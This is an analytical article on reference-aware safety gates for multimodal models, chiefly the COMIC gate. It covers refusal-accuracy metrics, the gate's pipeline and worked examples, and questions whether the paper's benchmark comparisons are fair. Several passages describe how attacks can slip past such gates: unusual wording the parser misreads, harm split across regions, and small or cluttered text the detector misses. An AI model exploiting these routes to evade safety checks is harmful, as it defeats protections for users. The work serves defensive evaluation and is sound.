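# Reference-aware safety gates for multimodal models and how accurately they refuse

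## What a reference-aware gate is and how its errors are counted

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use such models to read screenshots, scanned documents, charts and photographs, and much of what they type is incomplete without the image. A typical request, "Summarise the highlighted part", is harmless as text, but whether a model should carry it out depends on what is highlighted. In a scanned chemistry book, that could be a paragraph on the history of dyes or directions for making an explosive.

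A safety gate, which researchers more often call a guardrail, is a component that decides whether a request or an answer may pass. A gate that checks only the typed words will find nothing wrong in either case, and one that classifies the page as a whole may label it an ordinary textbook. A reference-aware gate first works out what the request refers to, or looks up other information relevant to the decision, and then forwards or refuses the request.

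### Two senses of "reference"

Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, use "reference-aware gate" to mean a gate that identifies the visual referent, the part of an image that words such as "this" or "step 3" point to. The referent may be a line of text, a boxed region, a button in an app or a node in a diagram. They argue that a gate should judge the operation–target pair, meaning what the user asks to have done and the visual referent it would be done to, rather than the text or the picture alone. For example, translating a threatening letter that somebody has received is a reasonable request, but rewriting it to make it more frightening is not. Their gate, also called COMIC, picks out the regions a request might refer to and scores the risk of the requested operation on each one before the model receives anything.

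Other gates look up written rules, labelled examples or notes on earlier cases before reaching a verdict. Their developers do not call them reference-aware, but these gates belong in the same discussion because their verdicts also depend on reference material and can go wrong in a similar way, when the gate retrieves the wrong material or does not use relevant material it has retrieved.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at Ant Group, describes a guard model (a model trained as a safety gate) that takes a list of plain-language rules along with the text and image. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if the content breaks a rule, the name of that rule. An operator can add a rule about financial advice, or add an exemption to an existing rule, without retraining the model. The correct verdict on the same image may then change. Risky content can count as safe if no active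 rule covers it.

A gate can use past cases instead of rules. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) builds a store of precedents, each consisting of an image, a caption, the policy at issue, a verdict and the model's reason for it. When a new image arrives, the system finds the closest precedent and puts its reasoning into the prompt. The system judges images alone, not requests that combine image and text, so it is only a partial example of the gates discussed here, though it shows how the lookup works. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoSafe, a less closely related system that retrieves the model's own notes on earlier cases and adds them to the prompt. EchoSafe has no separate gate, so the model itself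 either refuses or answers.

A reference-aware gate works out what a request is asking by finding the part of the image it refers to, and checks the rules to decide whether the request is allowed. It can get either step right and still fail at the other. For example, it may find the right paragraph but apply last year's rules, or apply the right rules to the wrong paragraph.

### Where a gate can sit

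In a multimodal model, a vision encoder first turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. A projection layer then converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture and text together, layer by layer, producing intermediate results called hidden states. It generates the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) lists five points where a gate can take readings: the raw input, the encoder's output, the projection layer's output, the hidden states and the finished answer.

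A coarser division is enough for most purposes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model guardrails, sorts guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model runs.

A gate placed before the model, such as COMIC, inspects the request and either forwards it or returns a fixed refusal. This saves the computation needed to generate an answer that nobody will see, and a blocked request never produces harmful text. However, the gate must decide before the model has responded. Models often refuse risky requests themselves or warn about the law, and Li and Zhan criticize input-only gates for blocking many exchanges that would have ended harmlessly. Disguised requests are also hard to catch, because the harm may not be apparent until the model answers.

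A gate that acts while the model is working uses hidden states or similar internal signals. Li and Zhan's own gate, OutGuard, uses hidden states to predict whether the upcoming answer will be harmful. Wang and colleagues point out that such a gate generally needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model over the internet does not have.

A gate can judge the actual answer after the model has finished it, which is in some ways the easier task. Systems differ in what they do with an answer that fails. Wang and colleagues describe a set-up that replaces it with a stock refusal. In *GSPR* (2025), a paper on guard models that reason about written policies, the system rejects the answer and generates a new one for the gate to check, while a blocked request gets an automatic refusal. In both set-ups, the user has to wait for the whole answer and then for the check.

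Chat services complicate this by showing an answer while the model is still writing it, so a verdict at the end comes too late to withhold what the user has already read. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, starts from this problem. Its gate uses the model's hidden states to judge the request before the first word of the answer appears, then keeps scoring as the answer grows so that the application can interrupt or steer it partway. An operator can also combine positions, running a lightweight check on all traffic and a slower, separate guard model on whatever that check flags.

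### Four outcomes

Suppose someone has decided, for each request in a test, whether the system should refuse it. The system then either refuses or answers, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The system refuses | The system answers |
|---|---|---|
| It should refuse | Right refusal | Unsafe compliance |
| It should answer | False refusal | Right answer |

Most safety research sets out to prevent unsafe compliance. The opposite error is false refusal, also called over-refusal. In an example from Zhang, He and colleagues, a user sends a photograph of a kitchen counter and asks what to do with the knife. The scene makes it clear that the question is about preparing food, so a system that refuses because there is a knife in the picture has made a false refusal. Oaphy and colleagues add that heavy blocking can burden people whose images are noisy, unusual or specialised, since a cautious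 gate may refuse because it cannot read an image well. Refusal accuracy means how well a gate avoids both errors.

Which row of the table a request belongs in depends on the rules in force. A request for the dosage of a prescription drug may belong in the bottom row for a hospital's assistant and in the top row for a homework app, so scoring a gate that reads rules requires specifying which rules applied.

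The left-hand column also doesn't show whether the gate or the model behind it refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, object that published safety figures usually add the two kinds of refusal together and credit the total to the gate. A gate that blocks very little can therefore look excellent in front of a cautious model. The two are easy to separate when the gate stands in front of the model. A blocked request never reaches the model, so both never refuse the same request, and the evaluator can recognise the gate's refusals by their fixed wording.

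Errors in checking answers need to be counted separately from errors in checking requests. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the two checks as distinct tasks, because a polite refusal of a harmful request is a safe answer. A gate that inspects answers should let that refusal through, even though a gate that inspects requests should have stopped the exchange earlier. This distinction also explains why Li and Zhan's term "over-refusal" is broader than "false refusal". They count it as over-refusal when a gate blocks any exchange whose answer would have been harmless, including a harmful request that the model was about to decline. In the table above, that block is a right refusal, so figures for over-refusal in their sense cannot be converted into figures for false refusal.

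Some requests do not fit either column well. He and colleagues give the case of a user who asks where the lift is and attaches a photograph showing flames and smoke. Giving directions to the lift would be dangerous, but a bare refusal would leave a person in a burning building without help. They therefore give the gate four possible actions: *allow* (give ordinary help), *warn* (help within limits, with a caution or correction), *review* (ask for clarification or verification first) and *refuse*. The choice between warning and review depends on what the evidence establishes. Visible fire calls for an immediate warning, but advice to use an extinguisher with an illegible label has to wait until somebody checks what is in it. A two-way test has to count each of these middle actions as either a refusal or an answer, and the choice affects the score.

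### From outcomes to rates

The most common measure in this field is the attack success rate. It comes from tests made up of adversarial requests, written to get past a system's defences.

Attack success rate = adversarial requests that produce a harmful answer ÷ all adversarial requests

A lower attack success rate is better. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the gate allows the exchange and the model's answer is harmful. Oaphy and colleagues define success the same way for attacks that work through a visual referent. The attack success rate therefore describes the gate and the model jointly. To measure the gate alone, Wang and colleagues define a pass-guardrail rate, the share of attacks that the gate lets through.

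Suppose a gate receives 100 adversarial requests, blocks 70 and forwards 30 to the model. The model refuses 18 of those 30, answers 2 with a harmless warning and gives harmful answers to the other 10. The pass-guardrail rate is 30%, the attack success rate is 10%, and the gate and model together refuse 88% of the requests. Because the two warnings are neither refusals nor harmful answers, subtracting a published attack success rate from 100% does not reliably give the refusal rate.

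To capture both errors, a test needs safe requests as well as unsafe ones. Zhang, He and colleagues use one rate for each row of the table and a third figure that combines them:

Refusal rate (RR) = right refusals ÷ all unsafe requests

Answer rate (AR) = right answers ÷ all safe requests

Contextual correctness rate (CCR) = 2 × RR × AR ÷ (RR + AR)

The false refusal rate is the percentage of safe requests that a system refuses, so a system that answers 85% of them has a false refusal rate of 15%. The contextual correctness rate is the harmonic mean of the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the answer rate on safe ones, which is closer to the lower of the two rates. A system that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and answers only 50% of safe ones has an ordinary average of 70% but a contextual correctness rate of about 64%.

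The gap widens as a system becomes more lopsided, and the extreme case is a gate that refuses everything. If it receives 100 unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, it gives no harmful answers, so its attack success rate is 0 ÷ 100, or zero, the best possible score. Its refusal rate is 100% and its answer rate is 0%, so its contextual correctness rate is 2 × 1 × 0 ÷ (1 + 0), or zero, the worst possible score. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 50%. Oaphy and colleagues acknowledge that blocking everything lowers attack success but leaves a system that nobody can use.

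*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on gates that check outputs, calls a guard *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output and *permissive* if it passes every permitted one. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, and the hard question is whether a single guard can be both. A gate that passes everything to a model that answers everything also has a contextual correctness rate of zero, in this case because its refusal rate is zero.

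The combined figure treats the two errors as interchangeable. A system that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and answers 60% of safe ones scores 72%, and so does one that refuses 60% and answers 90%. The difference would matter to a children's app or a medical library, so the separate rates still need to be reported alongside the combined one.

Many papers on guard models instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. For the unsafe class, recall is the share of unsafe items that the gate flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. Because precision depends on the mix of items in the test, F1 can penalize over-refusal much less than the harmonic mean described earlier. On the balanced test above, the gate that refuses everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of about 67%. If nine in ten of the test requests are unsafe,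 its F1 score rises to about 95%, even though it still refuses every safe request.

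## The design argument: judging the operation and its target together

Oaphy and colleagues built COMIC for requests that become harmful only when the model joins ordinary words to one part of an ordinary-looking image. In some cases, the typed sentence has a gap that only text from the image can fill. A gate that gives the whole input a single score has to catch these requests without identifying which part of the image the user meant.

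### How a single score loses a small region

Part of the difficulty is that averaging risk scores can hide a single risky paragraph. Suppose a scanned page has 20 paragraphs, of which one deserves a risk score of 0.95 and the other 19 deserve 0.02 each. The average is about 0.07, which would pass almost any threshold. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in medical slides, which software cuts into thousands of small tiles before looking for tumours. If the software averages the tile scores, the healthy tiles outweigh the few diseased ones and the slide is classified as healthy. Taking the highest tile score avoids that miss, but then one healthy tile with a mistakenly high score is enough to cause a false alarm. COMIC takes the highest score, so it is vulnerable to such false alarms.

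Few gates average paragraphs, but a single embedding of a whole image can behave much like such an average. CLIP, a widely used model, gives images and captions embeddings that lie close together when the two match. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the image's embedding is about as far from those labels as embeddings of random noise are. Position also matters. In one example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to its edge removed "dog" from the concepts with the most weight in the embedding. A classifier built on such embeddings would probably do badly on a busy screenshot with one dangerous line in the corner.

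The line may also be illegible by the time a model receives it, because many online services shrink large images first. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how small the letters in printed codes could be for seven models to read them. On a small image, every model could read letters 6 pixels tall or less at least half the time. For a photo of 7680 by 4320 pixels at default settings, they predict that the letters would have to be 10 to 13 pixels tall, and one vendor's default rejects a photo of that size.

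Enlarging the image solves only part of the problem, because a model also overlooks things when it has too much to search at once. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, separated the two effects by asking models to find every copy of a given symbol in architectural drawings. GPT-5.6 found 77% of the symbols when given one tile of a drawing per call, but only 47% when given eight tiles of the same scale per call, although such a call typically contained only four symbols.

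Newer models can make out smaller details. In the same study, Gemini 4 could work with targets less than half as wide as those Gemini 3.8 needed, with width measured in image tokens, the small patches into which a model divides a picture. A whole-input gate built on a current model should therefore miss fewer small regions than one built two years ago.

Better visual perception does not settle which region the user means, though. A capable guard model that reads the text and image together might work this out unprompted. Oaphy and colleagues object that most defences leave this step inside a model, where nobody can inspect it. That objection is reasonable, but weaker than the one against embedding classifiers, which may never register the region at all.

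### The pipeline, step by step

COMIC works outside the model, so it needs no access to the model's internals and does not change the model. It is designed for adversarial requests whose harm depends on what they refer to in an image. Its threat model excludes attackers who corrupt the training data, tamper with the model or the policy, or have privileged access to the system.

The gate first runs a fixed parsing routine on the typed request. The routine compares the request's verbs and phrases with a short list of operations, such as summarising, translating, extracting, rewriting, explaining, following instructions and answering a question about the image. It also picks a reference type, which records whether the words point to a highlighted region, a numbered step, some other kind of referent or nothing in particular.

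If the request doesn't refer to a specific part of the image, as with "What season is it in this photo?", COMIC falls back on ordinary moderation. It checks the typed words together with any available information about the whole image, such as recognised text or a general caption, and forwards the request if it finds nothing that openly breaks the policy.

Otherwise, COMIC builds a list of candidate regions. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictured text into characters, finds the regions that contain writing. For buttons, icons, diagram nodes and other objects, COMIC uses boxes proposed by an open-vocabulary detector, which can look for things described in free text and has no fixed list of categories. COMIC then merges and filters the boxes and records each candidate's text or description, position, confidence value and type.

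Another set of fixed rules scores how well each candidate fits the user's words. The rules compare meaning, shared words, position and layout, so "step 3" favours an item numbered 3 and "the boxed text" favours text inside a frame. COMIC keeps the K best candidates, with K = 5 in the experiments, because several regions of a crowded screenshot may plausibly match the request and the dangerous one may not score highest.

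The gate then scores the risk of carrying out the requested operation on each of the five regions. Each score is based on the request, the operation, and the region's text, appearance, layout and type. COMIC uses the highest of the five scores as the risk of the whole request.

Before forwarding anything, it also computes an evidence-quality score, q. This combines the confidence of the OCR and of the detector, how well the candidates cover the image, how many candidates remain, and the grounding margin, which is the gap in fit between the best candidate and its rivals. Blurred text lowers q, and so does a near-tie between two regions. The routing rule uses both numbers:

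Forward if (highest risk among the kept candidates) < τₛ and q ≥ τ_q

Block otherwise

Here τₛ is the risk threshold and τ_q is the quality threshold. Oaphy and colleagues chose both using a separate calibration set, prioritizing low attack success while limiting the damage to harmless requests.

COMIC's parser, fit score and risk score are all untrained. The risk score converts a weighted sum into probabilities, like the last layer of a neural classifier, but the paper describes it as a fixed mapping calibrated by rules. An operator can therefore add COMIC to an existing model without collecting training data, and can trace a bad verdict to the step that caused it. OCR and the proposals take most of the running time. The disadvantage is that a list of verbs and phrases covers only the wordings its designers thought of.

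### The formula behind the pipeline

Oaphy and colleagues express the idea as a factorised probability. Write P for the typed request, I for the image, o for an operation, r for a reference type, i for a candidate region and y for the safety label. Then:

p(y | P, I) = Σₒ,ᵣ,ᵢ p(y | o, i, P, I) × p(i | o, r, P, I) × p(o, r | P)

The last factor is the probability that the user is asking for a given operation with a given kind of reference. The middle factor is the probability that, on this reading, the user means region i. The first factor is the probability of each safety label if the model performs that operation on that region. Multiplying the three and summing over every combination gives the overall probability that the request is unsafe, with each reading weighted by its probability.

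In practice, the gate departs from this formula in two ways. For regions, it uses a maximum instead of the weighted sum, which is more cautious. For the operation and the reference type, it uses only the most likely reading, which can be less cautious.

The second departure deserves more attention than it gets. If the parser mistakes "make this more forceful" for a request to summarise, COMIC has no second-choice operation to fall back on, so it scores all five regions for the wrong one. With a threatening letter, COMIC could then comply with a request it would otherwise have correctly blocked. If the parser fails to notice that the user is pointing at anything, the request goes to ordinary moderation, the kind of check COMIC was meant to improve on. The failures that Oaphy and colleagues list all concern regions, not misread operations. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future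 work, and such attackers would have reason to look for unusual wording that the parser misreads.

### Two pages through the gate

The numbers in the following example are all invented, including a risk threshold of 0.50 and a quality threshold of 0.60. A user uploads one of two pages from a scanned chemistry book and types "Summarise the highlighted part". The highlighted paragraph covers the history of dyes on page A and gives directions for making an explosive on page B. For both pages, the parser returns summarising as the operation and a highlighted region as the reference.

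| Candidate region | Fit, page A | Risk, page A | Fit, page B | Risk, page B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted paragraph | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Boxed safety note | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Caption | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Page heading | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Photograph | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| **Highest risk** | | 0.10 | | 0.93 |
| **Evidence quality** | | 0.85 | | 0.84 |
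| **Verdict** | | Forward | | Block |

Page A passes both tests. Page B fails on risk, even though the gate read it almost as clearly. If COMIC had averaged page B's five risks, the result would have been 0.23 and the request would have been allowed.

In a variant of page B, the explosive directions are still there, but the user has highlighted a different paragraph, on dyes, and asks for a summary of it. The dye paragraph has a risk of 0.04 and is clearly the best fit. The directions fit poorly, at 0.30, but the page has so few regions that they still make the top five. Their risk is 0.93, so COMIC blocks the request.

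The factorised formula would instead have put this case well under the threshold. If the dye paragraph has a 95% chance of being the one the user meant and the directions have a 5% chance, the weighted risk is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.93, or about 0.08. In COMIC's actual rule, the fit score determines which candidates make the list and contributes to the grounding margin, but it does not reduce the risk of an unlikely candidate. The risk score does take the request into account, so suitable rules could lower the risk of a region that the user clearly did not mean. Without such rules, on a page with five or fewer regions, COMIC's decision depends mainly on whether any region would be dangerous to summarise, and the user's choice of region has little effect.

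There is a case for this caution, because the gate forwards the whole image rather than only the approved region. The model then does its own grounding, which may not agree with the gate's. If the model picked the directions by mistake, the gate's confidence about the dye paragraph would be no protection. An operator worried about explosives might accept some refusals on such pages, but they are still false refusals and a test should count them.

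A last variation is a poor photograph of page A, taken at an angle in bad light. The highest risk is still 0.10. But the OCR reads many words with low confidence and q falls to 0.45, so COMIC blocks this one too.

### What the inequality establishes

Oaphy and colleagues support the design with a short inequality. Suppose the detector or the OCR has proposed the true adversarial target, COMIC has kept it among its top candidates, and its risk score is at least as high as the score that a whole-input moderator would give. Then:

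highest risk among the kept candidates ≥ whole-input risk

The proof takes one step, since a maximum is at least as large as any number in the list. The paper presents the result as an intuition rather than a universal guarantee, which is fair. The inequality depends almost entirely on its conditions, so it is only as useful as they are realistic.

Detectors usually do propose the target when it is an ordinary object. *Connecting the Dots* (2025) compared four open-vocabulary detectors on targets that covered less than 5% of the image, and the detectors found 90% to 97% of them. Detectors miss unfamiliar objects more often. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), the detector Grounding DINO, prompted with a list of 80 everyday categories, boxed 99.9% of the targets in those categories on one benchmark and 89% of the rest. Among photographs from a source with mostly small targets,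 it boxed 83% of the objects that the list did not cover. A proposal generator that needs no prompt reached 97% and 96% on the same two groups, which means that much of the loss came from the list and not from the pictures.

Those tests used referring expressions about objects, and COMIC also has to find text. More importantly, an attacker can choose images that are harder than average. Oaphy and colleagues expect misses on small, stylised, low-contrast or cluttered content, all of which an attacker can use. When COMIC misses a region, the later steps cannot recover it. The quality score may not help much either. It includes a measure of coverage, but an unboxed region has no low confidence value to pull the score down. The dangerous cases are those in which the model behind the gate can read something that the gate cannot, since the attack fails if neither can read it.

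The target must also be among the five candidates kept. A dense form or a screenshot full of menus can contain dozens of candidates, and several may match the words equally well. COMIC relies on the grounding margin to detect such ties. Evidence suggests that multimodal models easily overlook visual ambiguity. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) showed models scenes from a robot's point of view with instructions such as "pass me the mug" and asked whether each instruction was ambiguous. The two best models overall recognised only 33% and 40% of cases where the scene contained several objects of the kind named. When several objects shared the attribute mentioned, such as being white, they recognised 55% and 53%. When the wording itself was incomplete, they recognised at least 93%.

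These rates do not carry over directly to COMIC, which computes the margin from its fit scores instead of asking a model whether the request is ambiguous. Two similar mugs should receive similar scores and produce a small margin, but only if the detector has boxed both mugs and the rules treat them alike. A gate can also flag too many requests as ambiguous. One Japanese model in the same study caught 98% of the visually ambiguous cases but correctly passed only 8% of the clear instructions, because it called almost everything ambiguous. A margin rule set too strictly would likewise cause false refusals of clear instructions.

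Conversation adds another kind of ambiguity. Cecchinato and colleagues found that earlier dialogue helped a great deal with interpreting pronouns and omitted words, but much less with telling similar objects apart. COMIC's formulas cover the current request and image. If a user asks for a translation of one paragraph and then types "and the next one", the new request names no operation, so the gate would need the previous turn to interpret it.

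The remaining condition is that the target's own risk score must be at least as high as the whole-input score. A region can lose its meaning when a system separates it from its surroundings, so a close look at the dangerous part may be less alarming than a look at the whole input. For example, a table of quantities can seem harmless without the heading above it. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *VModA*, which describes an earlier image moderator that also enlarges detected regions. When their model judged a crop alone, its answers often included guesses about what lay outside the crop. They changed the input so that the model saw the whole image with the region marked, next to an enlargement of that region. COMIC's risk score includes layout cues and the region's own text and appearance, but its formula has no separate term for the content of the rest of the page.

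A designer could guarantee the inequality by adding the whole-input score to the scores over which COMIC takes the maximum. The gate would then never score a request lower than the whole-input moderator does, but it would also repeat all of the moderator's false alarms in addition to its own.

### Why it does not predict fewer false refusals

At the same threshold, higher risk scores can only increase blocking, so COMIC should miss fewer attacks than a whole-input gate when the inequality's conditions hold. The inequality gives no reason to expect fewer false refusals, which would require either that harmless requests score lower under COMIC than under whole-input moderation or that the scores for harmless and harmful requests move far enough apart to allow a higher threshold.

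Taking a maximum over several candidates tends to make the gate block more harmless requests. Suppose each of the five regions on a harmless page independently has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm. All five stay below the threshold with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the gate blocks the other 9.6% of harmless requests. It would block 2% with one candidate and 18% with ten. To get back to 2% with five candidates, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate for each region to about 0.4%.

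Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. Regions on one page share a typeface, a subject and often a camera, so a scorer that misjudges one may well misjudge others on the page. The total rate would stay at 2% if all the errors fell on the same pages and rise to 10% if no two errors shared a page. Finding the true rate within that range requires a test on harmless images with several plausible referents.

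A similar pattern appears in other systems that flag an input if any one of several checks is positive. VModA, one such system, checks the whole image, then enlarged regions, then a series of descriptions. Bao and colleagues tested it on protest photographs that already had violence scores from 0 to 1. It flagged more of the violent images than three commercial tools did, but also more of the supposedly non-violent ones. At scores of 0.6 and above, VModA flagged at least 81% of the images in every band with each of four underlying models, while the commercial tools flagged 23% to 57%. Among images with a score of zero, VModA flagged 8% to 30% and the commercial tools 0% to 4%. Not all of those flags were mistakes, because some zero-score images contained aggressive text or racist symbols that the dataset's labels ignored. The results also don't isolate the effect of zooming, since VModA runs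 several other checks.

Stacked text monitors have the same difficulty. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested pairs of monitors that flag a request if either monitor does. With each monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When the combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

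COMIC's evidence-quality rule adds to the false refusals because it can turn a forwarded request into a refusal but never the reverse. If 5% of harmless images failed the quality test, independently of the risk scores, the 9.6% in the calculation above would rise to about 14%. These added refusals would be more common for people who photograph documents with a cheap phone, submit dense forms or use a script the OCR reads badly than for people who upload clean files. Oaphy and colleagues acknowledge that performance may vary across languages, scripts and visual styles.

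They answer the general worry by saying that the gate intervenes only when an operation–target pair looks unsafe or the evidence is too weak, and should otherwise leave harmless visual questions alone. On this view, more accurate grounding should recover utility, because a better detector and fit score would produce fewer ties and doubtful readings, so fewer requests would fail for weak evidence. Judging the operation should also help, as with the request to translate a threatening letter. They also report good scores on a benchmark of harmless questions, which need separate examination.

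The argument is plausible for the quality rule but less convincing for the maximum, because even perfect grounding would not help the user who highlighted the paragraph about dyes. As long as the gate keeps five candidates and gives the four unlikely ones full weight, the directions elsewhere on the page can still block the request. To prevent this, the designer would have to reduce K when the grounding is clear, or give less weight to the risk from candidates that fit poorly. Either change gives up some protection when the gate is confident and wrong.

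An alternative to the quality rule, which COMIC does not use, is to look at the image again. Vohra and Xu tried a two-step zoom, in which a model names the region it needs and then receives that region cropped from the original file. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on questions about small details in large photos from 68% to 83%. The extra look need not happen every time, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 was nearly as accurate when photos were split into tiles only after an unsure reply as when they were always split (82.9% against 83.5%). A gate could similarly enlarge a doubtful region, or ask the user for a clearer picture, before refusing.

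This depends on a reliable warning that something is missing. When the whole photo had lost the detail, the Claude and Gemini models Vohra and Xu tested answered that they could not tell in about half the cases. In the rest, Claude was usually hesitant, but Gemini gave confident wrong answers, which made up 43% to 48% of all its lost-detail cases. A designer would therefore have to check that low quality scores coincide with bad readings for the OCR and detector in use. Extra magnification also needs some care, because Shi and colleagues found that splitting an image helped most when targets were small but lowered recall when the tiles showed their contents at a smaller scale than the original input.

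### Harm spread over several regions

COMIC can also fail when no single region is dangerous on its own. An image might contain a list of materials in one box, quantities in another and a sequence of actions in a third, each harmless to summarise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gate gives them risks of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.18, while a reader who saw all three together would put the risk at 0.90. COMIC uses the maximum, 0.18, and forwards the request. Oaphy and colleagues admit this limit and say that dealing with it will probably require reasoning about relations between regions.

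In this situation a whole-input gate may do better, because it processes all the pieces together. The inequality does not apply, since no single region scores as high as the page. The two approaches therefore miss different cases, which is a reason to run both if the operator can tolerate the additional false refusals.

Extending COMIC to combinations of regions would also increase false alarms. Five candidates form 31 groups, counting single regions, pairs and larger sets. If each group had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the gate would block about 47% of harmless requests. The real figure should be lower because the groups overlap, so their errors would be far from independent. Even so, a designer could not simply score every group and take the maximum, and would need a way to select the few combinations that the user's request brings together.

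## Attack-benchmark tests: what COMIC's results do and do not show

COMIC's design should catch attacks whose harm lies in one readable region of an image, and Oaphy and colleagues tested it on two collections of attacks. They placed the gate in front of four open models: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL and the smaller version of MiniGPT-4 (7B, for roughly 7 billion parameters). All four date from 2023 or early 2024. Their age should not affect the gate's verdicts, because COMIC decides before the model receives the request, but it can affect the number of harmful answers. A newer model may refuse more of the harmful requests that the gate lets through, or it may read small print that an older model would miss.

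### The tests and the scores

Oaphy and colleagues used 500 items from FigStep, the main attack test, which presents harmful requests as text inside images, and 150 from JailBreakV-28K, a more varied collection. The correct response to every item is a refusal. To check that the gate did not affect ordinary use, they ran MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions that test recognition, knowledge, reading, spatial awareness, writing and maths. They also measured the time per request.

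They compared COMIC with the undefended models and with four other defences. One is a fixed safety prompt called FigStep, the same name as the attack test. AdaShield adds a longer safety prompt, and CoCA increases a written safety principle's influence on the model's choice of words. Immune, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) introduced in *IMMUNE*, uses a second model to score possible next words for safety and steers the answer towards the safer ones. All four change how the model answers rather than adding a separate gate.

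These are the attack success rates for COMIC and for Immune, the strongest rival overall:

| Model | FigStep, no defence | FigStep, Immune | FigStep, COMIC | JailBreakV-28K, Immune | JailBreakV-28K, COMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.58% | 4.23% | 0.08% | 2.10% | 2.70% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 14.68% | 1.21% | 0.08% | 2.45% | 2.70% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 11.95% | 4.43% | 0.09% | 18.34% | 2.90% |
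| Qwen-VL | 24.01% | 3.23% | 0.11% | 8.58% | 3.20% |

COMIC has the lowest rate for every model on FigStep. On JailBreakV-28K, it has the lowest rate for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL, but Immune's rate is slightly lower for the two LLaVA models.

The scores for ordinary ability and the running times also look good:

| Model | MM-Vet, no defence | MM-Vet, COMIC | Seconds, no defence | Seconds, COMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
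| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 3.48 | 3.72 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 20.0 | 24.9 | 10.38 | 11.03 |
| Qwen-VL | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.91 | 2.16 |

In its reported results, COMIC stops nearly every attack, does not reduce the models' abilities, and adds 0.24 to 0.65 seconds per request. The comparisons behind these results are weaker than they appear in the tables.

### Where the comparison figures come from

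Oaphy and colleagues report 32 attack success rates for the rival defences, one for each combination of four defences, four models and two attack sets. All 32 match, to two decimal places, averages that Ghosal and colleagues had already published. The undefended rates on FigStep also match.

Oaphy and colleagues state that all defences ran under a "fixed inference protocol" with common settings for generating answers. But 32 of the results for rival defences match earlier ones to the hundredth of a percentage point, which would be very unlikely in a fresh run. Some of the figures also could not come from a single pass over 500 items. CoCA's rate of 13.34% on LLaVA-1.6, for example, would mean 66.7 successful attacks. The rivals' figures therefore almost certainly come from the Immune paper and reflect its test items and counting rules.

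Reusing published baselines is common and saves a lot of computing, but the comparison is fair only if the new test repeats the old conditions. There are several reasons to doubt that the JailBreakV-28K test did.

The items probably differ. According to *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), the benchmark contains three kinds of text-based attack and two of image-based attack. Ghosal and colleagues used only the text-based kinds and paired each with four types of image, including blank images and random noise. Their test also had far more than 150 items. Many of their results for one kind of text-based attack are multiples of 1/74 (62.16%, for instance, is 46/74), so that kind alone seems to account for nearly 300 items across the four image types.

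Oaphy and colleagues do not give the mix of attacks in their 150. If they too used text-based attacks, the harmful request is in the typed text and the image may contain nothing to refer to. COMIC should send such requests to its fallback, an ordinary moderation check, so a low attack success rate would be little evidence of how well COMIC finds visual referents. If they included image-based attacks, they tested COMIC on something Immune's figures do not cover.

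The counting rules may differ too. Ghosal and colleagues generated three answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if a judge flagged any of them. Oaphy and colleagues do not mention repeated answers. If they generated only one per request, COMIC's 3.2% attack success rate on Qwen-VL would be between 3.2% and 9.6% under the any-of-three rule, depending on whether the same requests succeeded each time. Immune's 8.58% falls inside that range, so COMIC's apparent lead on Qwen-VL could come entirely from this difference in counting. The lead on MiniGPT-4 is harder to explain this way, since tripling COMIC's 2.9% gives 8.7%, well below Immune's 18.34%. A difference in the test items could still account for some or all of that lead.

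A person or program also has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Ghosal and colleagues used a judge based on the guard model Llama Guard 3 for JailBreakV-28K and GPT-4 for FigStep. Oaphy and colleagues do not name a judge, which matters because strict and lenient judges can report very different rates of harmful answers for the same set of answers.

The way Oaphy and colleagues cleaned the data may favour COMIC. They discarded attacks that depended on text in the image if that text was unreadable, but they do not explain how they judged readability. Discarding these attacks is sensible if the models could not read the text. But if the test was whether OCR software could extract the text, they removed the cases in which a model might read something that the gate could not.

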